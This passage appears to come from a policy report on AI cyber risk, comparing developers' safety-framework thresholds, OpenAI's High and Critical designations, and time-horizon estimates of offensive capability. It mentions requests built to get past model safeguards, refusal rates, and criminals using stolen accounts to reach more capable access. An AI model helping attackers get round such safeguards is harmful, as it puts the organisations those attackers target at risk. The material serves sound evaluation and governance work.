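Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of AI helping low-level or high-level attackers more, and no single factor explained the increases. They compared the factors on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. If the number of attackers doubles and their success rate quadruples, harm rises eightfold, and on that scale the first change accounts for a third of the rise and the second for two-thirds. The largest contributor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

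That last result seems to count against the view that AI mainly multiplies skilled operators. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. Real attackers have been less cautious than this. One extortionist hit 17 organisations in a month, so the models may underestimate AI's effect on the number of attempts.

The two falls are probably misleading as well. The simulated experts thought AI could slow attackers down or mislead them, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowers an average even if the most likely value stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. For example, with invented numbers, a most likely value of 20 and a range from 10 to 200 give an average of 48. If the top of the range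 falls to 40, the average falls to 22, though the most likely value is still 20. The apparent fall in OC5 harm is therefore poor evidence that AI does little for elite states.

The large rise for OC1 phishing also calls for caution, because the benchmark scores do little to support it. Phishing depends on persuasive writing and research into victims, which neither benchmark tests. The result may well be correct, since models write convincing emails.

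### How far such estimates can settle the dispute

The uncertainty within one scenario is much larger than the changes between levels of AI. In the example of ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' most likely figure for yearly harm was about $103 million with the AI of autumn 2025 and $196 million with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. But the 5th to 95th percentile range was $9 million to $1.7 billion in the first case and $30 million to $2.9 billion in the second. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger. A disagreement that large could easily change the order of the tiers.

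The scenarios also differ in too many ways to compare tiers cleanly. The OC1 attackers send fraudulent emails to small businesses and the OC4 attackers sabotage electricity companies, so a difference in uplift might come from the target or the method rather than the attacker. Each scenario covers only a small part of what a tier does. The ransomware example, for instance, covers ten gangs out of an assumed total of about 200. The models leave out improvements in defence, don't treat extreme losses separately, and can't easily handle attacks that nobody makes today, because any multiple of a zero baseline is zero.

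In a comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, one reader guessed that asking experts directly about yearly harm would work better than estimating it step by step from benchmark tasks. It might, since each extra step can introduce an error. But two experts who give different totals may not know why they disagree. Separate estimates would show whether they differ about, say, the number of attackers or the damage. Murray and colleagues offer their numbers mainly to help locate such disagreements and advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

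An assessor can get further by calculating how many amateurs it would take to change the ranking. With the success rates and damage in the first case, amateurs would add more harm than the elite groups' $500 million only if there were more than 250,000 of them. In the third case, about 31,000 would be enough. Experts who can't estimate the number of willing amateurs to within a factor of ten may still agree that it is above or below one of these figures. The higher bands should come first if the number is clearly below 31,000, even under the more pessimistic assumptions, and the 1–8 hour band should come first if it is clearly above 250,000. Between the two, the answer depends on how much damage a typical amateur could do, which investigators could estimate from the victims of attackers like the one in the OALABS case.

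## Turning horizon bands into safety thresholds

A company that knows which attackers worry it most still needs a rule for deciding when a model requires stronger safeguards. Many developers publish such rules in safety frameworks, which set thresholds and the precautions to take when a model reaches them. Some of these frameworks now also have a legal role. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with its older Preparedness Framework, to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Most cyber thresholds describe attackers with undefined labels, and horizon bands could make these thresholds easier to check.

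### Attackers and time in company thresholds

Seven of the twelve frameworks that Zhang surveyed in April 2026 describe a cyber attacker in some way. The other five, from Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI, don't. Google DeepMind's framework mentions well-resourced state actors, while the one from the Emirati company G42 mentions "a determined actor", a term that fits almost any attacker. Only Magic's and Meta's include a length of time. Zhang points out that evaluators must therefore guess about basic choices, such as whether to give a model five tries at a task or a hundred.

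Magic's 2024 clause is the most specific. Its threshold is that a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Three months is 480 working hours, the bottom of OC3's span per person, and $1 million is OC3's budget ceiling. But a lone undergraduate has the headcount of OC1 or OC2, so this attacker doesn't fit any one level. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened range cost $168, so $1 million would now pay for almost 6,000 such runs.

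Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* has the wording closest to a time horizon. It includes a scenario in which AI automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take teams of experts an average of "one month or more" to find. The AI must also do this for much less money or time than anyone could without frontier AI, and the result must be large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

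A month of work is 160 hours per team member, which is the lower boundary of the top horizon band. Meta doesn't specify the team's size, but a team of five would work 800 hours in total. The month covers only finding the flaw, so exploiting it would add hours. But a model can divide the search into many short attempts, so it might meet the description with a horizon well below 160 hours.

This version replaced an earlier one in April 2026, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The older wording appears in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes most leading developers. Meta used to ask whether AI could exploit critical flaws before defenders could find and fix them. Testers can't easily measure that before releasing a model, but they can at least estimate how long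 experts would take to find a flaw. Meta also changed a scenario about breaking into a large organisation. It now assumes security typical of that kind of organisation instead of best-practice security, so a weaker model could meet it.

Amazon and Microsoft define their thresholds using labels for attacker skill. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it provides material uplift that enables a "moderately skilled actor" to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon's example of such an actor is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive security. Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical. At the high level, a model gives a "low-to-medium skilled" attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. At the critical level, it either gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help to find and exploit major vulnerabilities or enables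 a well-resourced expert to develop new strategies against well-protected targets.

The same student could count as moderately skilled under Amazon's policy and low-skilled under Microsoft's, since Microsoft doesn't define "low-skilled". Years of experience, which AISI uses to grade the expertise a task requires, would be a better measure of both skill levels.

OpenAI defines its levels by what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two that matter here:

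- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations.
- **Critical:** the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or it can invent and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

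*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level is vague and that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. The case of the extortionist who attacked 17 organisations in a month supports the second point, because a person directed that campaign. OpenAI's definition of High gives automation only as an example of removing bottlenecks, so it could also cover AI that helps human hackers. But the tests OpenAI used to apply the level all measured a model working alone.

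### How OpenAI applied its levels in 2026

GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of CTF challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI judged the newer model to be still below its High threshold. But Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that by December the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level.

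On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that served as early warnings: professional-level CTF challenges, a measure of how consistently the model could exploit known kinds of flaws in web applications, and a cyber range. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious, and Fortune (2026) quotes him calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High.

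The margin on at least one test was small. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% for consistency, while GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for High, scored 87%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three successes. OpenAI also acknowledged that its range had no defenders and that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for High. Both are good reasons to treat the designation as a precaution rather than a measurement.

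Critical followed the same pattern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company couldn't rule out that level for Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached it. The evidence included a perfect score on a public test of developing attacks from known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two zero-days while attempting it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

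All of this is evidence about finding and exploiting zero-days. It is much weaker evidence on whether Astra can invent a strategy for attacking a defended organisation, but either ability is enough for Critical. It is a matter of judgement whether results on one browser and one operating system show that Astra can attack "many" hardened systems. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

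In November, OpenAI gave a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, the same "Critical" rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped to develop working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Even with this rating, the model couldn't defeat fully hardened targets in one set of tests, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*.

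Neither the February system card's case for High nor the September announcement relies on a time horizon. They came less than seven months apart, and at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, horizons would have grown only about 2.7-fold. Either OpenAI's two levels are closer together than they sound, progress was faster than the trend, or the levels depend mainly on abilities that horizons don't measure.

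### Which thresholds a horizon could inform

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds based on training compute, a model's capabilities, particular harmful outcomes, and the overall level of risk. A time horizon measures capability, so it can help determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It has to be combined with other estimates before it can inform a threshold for outcomes or risk.

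| Threshold | What a horizon could inform | What needs other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: flaws that take expert teams a month to find | Whether the model can do searches of that length | The size of the team, the savings in cost or time, and the resulting losses |
| Amazon: valuable new vulnerabilities for a moderately skilled attacker | Whether the model can find and exploit them alone | Whether such a person does better with the model than without it |
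| Microsoft, high level: disruptive attacks by low-to-medium-skilled attackers | Whether the model can do the long jobs involved | How much these attackers gain |
| OpenAI, High: bottlenecks to scaling operations | The length of operation the model can automate | Whether the targets are reasonably hardened |
| OpenAI, Critical: zero-days in many hardened systems, or new strategies | Whether the model can keep up long projects | The number of systems, the severity of the flaws and the novelty of the strategy |
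| Google DeepMind: added expected harm at severe scale | The chance that an attempt succeeds | The number of attackers, their attempts and the damage |

Novelty is particularly hard to express in hours. An expert might think of a new strategy in an afternoon or never think of it at all, and timing other experts on known problems wouldn't show which. For thresholds defined by a skill label, the main missing evidence is a randomised trial with people who match that label.

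The Forum's guide describes a consensus on two dangers: AI that lets non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. It also notes that companies haven't agreed on what "significant" uplift means, and that most frameworks don't cover what highly skilled, well-resourced attackers could do with AI. Horizon bands would help fill this last gap, since the bands above 40 hours concern those attackers. But the bands can't be used to determine how much uplift is too much, because that depends on how much harm is acceptable.

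### A specimen threshold

No company uses the following threshold. It shows what one would have to include for two evaluators to reach the same answer:

> The developer will not release a version of a model that would let an OC3 criminal syndicate do what now takes a state's experts. It will assume that a model would do this if the model, working alone, succeeds on 80% of first attempts at tasks that take one expert 160 hours. In each task, the model must get into a company network from outside and retrieve a named document. The network is fully updated, and a security team monitors it and responds to intrusions. Each attempt may use up to 1 billion tokens. Testers use the version of the model that such a syndicate could obtain, including through a stolen customer account.

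The threshold names an attacker tier because uplift depends on who uses the model. If it only mentioned "significant uplift", a developer could test novices, find that a new model helped them no more than the last one, and miss a large gain for syndicates. Novices may stop benefiting from better models once staying hidden and collecting money limit them more than hacking does.

A threshold also has to specify the kind of task, because models are much better at some tasks than others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is much better at attacking networks than at avoiding detection. An evaluator who filled the suite with network attacks would report a far longer horizon than one who tested evasion, though both could claim to have measured cyber ability. The specimen threshold requires a whole intrusion because the steps of an intrusion depend on one another. Searching for flaws would be a poor choice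 here because it divides so easily into short attempts.

Success rates are easy to misread unless the threshold specifies how many tries the model gets. OpenAI counted a CTF challenge as solved if GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on at least one of 12 tries, but its consistency test used the success rate on single tries. A model with a 20% chance on each try would score about 93% by the first method, if the tries were independent, and 20% by the second. A syndicate can make many tries, but on a monitored network each failure may alert the defenders, so the single-try success rate is the better measure here.

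A larger token budget can by itself move a model into a higher horizon band. Lyptus found that raising the budget more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon. At the per-token price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300. OC3's $1 million would pay for more than 400 attempts of that size, so testing with a much lower token cap would underestimate what a syndicate can do.

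If the threshold doesn't specify the level of access, a company can choose which of two very different results to use. OpenAI's published scores for Astra on developing attacks came from a version with special access for defenders, while the ordinary version refuses much of this work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The special-access version shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, while the ordinary version is closer to what a criminal would get. The specimen threshold includes stolen accounts because criminals have already used them, and a stolen account may have more access than one they could open themselves.

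A threshold needs to describe the target's defences because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies haven't settled what counts as best-practice or state-of-the-art security. A model that solved AISI's hardened range every time might still fall short of the specimen threshold, because that range had no security team. A developer who ignored this difference could restrict a model too early. A developer could also restrict a model too late, because a model that fails against a vigilant company may still succeed against most of the companies a syndicate would choose.

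Even with all six terms specified, one test shouldn't decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Forum recommends combining several evaluations with other evidence, since no single result is likely to be conclusive. A developer should therefore also look for the effect the specimen threshold is meant to predict, such as syndicates attempting operations that only states used to attempt.

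### How much time remains

A threshold is more useful if the developer knows roughly when a model might reach it. If a horizon doubles every D months, it will be 2^(m/D) times as long after m months. Setting the result equal to the target gives

months = D × log2(target/current)

Suppose the current 80% horizon is 12 hours and the target is 160 hours. The target is 13.3 times the current horizon, or about 3.74 doublings away. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, reaching it would take about 18 months. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, it would take about 30 months.

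The starting point matters as much as the rate, and it is uncertain because the strongest models have reached the 12-hour limit of AISI's suite. If the true horizon is already 40 hours, the time remaining falls by almost half:

| Assumed current horizon | Months to 160 hours, doubling every 4.7 months | Months to 160 hours, doubling every 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 18 | 30 |
| 24 hours | 13 | 22 |
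| 40 hours | 9 | 16 |

These calculations show how long the growth would take at a constant rate, and they are not forecasts. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well above the 4.7-month trend. The calculation also assumes that the current horizon and the target refer to the same kind of test, but the specimen involves monitored networks, unlike AISI's suite, and allows 400 times as many tokens. The defenders would increase the time needed to reach the target and the extra tokens would reduce it, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

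The safety margin should include the 12-month difference between the 18- and 30-month estimates. If a developer plans for 30 months and has only 18, its safeguards will be a year late. That is usually worse than building them early, so planning should start from the faster rate rather than the average of the two.

A developer can then turn the margin into a warning level. If it needs six months to build and test its safeguards and evaluates its models every three months, it should start work when a model could be nine months from the threshold. At the faster rate, that is when the horizon reaches 160/2^(9/4.7), or about 42 hours. At the slower rate, it is 73 hours. The sensible warning level is 42 hours, close to the boundary between the third and fourth bands.

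That still doesn't account for sudden jumps. If a new model might have a horizon four times as long as the trend implies, the warning level should be a quarter as high, about 11 hours. The strongest models have probably passed that already, so a developer that takes such jumps seriously should be preparing now.

Preparing early has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The company also expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work. A developer can reduce these drawbacks by building safeguards at the warning level but switching on the most disruptive ones only when new evidence suggests the threshold is near.

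### Signs that the mapping has failed

Horizon bands are a theory about which attackers a model helps, so developers need to watch for signs that the bands are wrong. Four signs would be especially serious.

Once a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, the suite can no longer measure the model's full horizon. Evaluators should then report "at least 12 hours" and treat the model as possibly belonging to the next band until they have longer tasks. Building those will be expensive. Timing three experts on each of twenty 160-hour tasks would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work, and even then a model that solved 16 of the 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, which may reveal a model's limits sooner than very long tasks would.

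**A model's band can change with the test suite.** According to Atom Heart Magazine, GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios at least once, against 8 for Astra, but on another test it solved 90 of 288 challenges, against 96 for Astra. Which model is stronger therefore depends partly on the test. Evaluators can check whether a model's band depends on the choice of tasks by recalculating its horizon several times, leaving out a different group of tasks each time. If the band changes, they should publish a separate horizon for each kind of task and use the one for the tasks that most resemble the attacker's work.

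**Real cases contradict the band.** This has already happened. Criminals and a state group used models with horizons of probably under an hour to attack at a larger scale. An assessor should first check which model the attackers used, what software they had built around it and what they could do before. If the contradiction remains, the boundary has to move. One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that a certain kind of attacker can't benefit yet, but it can't show how many attackers of that kind do. Timing experts as they repeat the main steps of a real intrusion would help to place the boundary more accurately.

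**Attacker baselines have changed.** The Frontier Model Forum reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents throughout their operations. The abilities of an attacker at a given level in 2024 are therefore no longer a good guide to what the same attacker can do now without the next model.

Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose a criminal group succeeds in 5% of its attacks without AI, and each of four successive models adds five percentage points. A company that makes this comparison may call none of the gains significant, although the group's success rate has risen fivefold to 25%. Meta avoids this problem by comparing its models with a world without frontier AI. But that comparison doesn't show how many successful attacks a company would prevent by withholding the latest model, because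 the group would still succeed 20% of the time with the previous one.

Evaluators should therefore measure both differences. They can use the comparison without AI to judge how far risk has risen, and the comparison with models already available to judge what withholding a new one would achieve. The comparison without AI will get harder as fewer security professionals work that way. Evaluators can still record how long people take and how often they succeed without AI, and they should keep the tasks and results to compare with later models.
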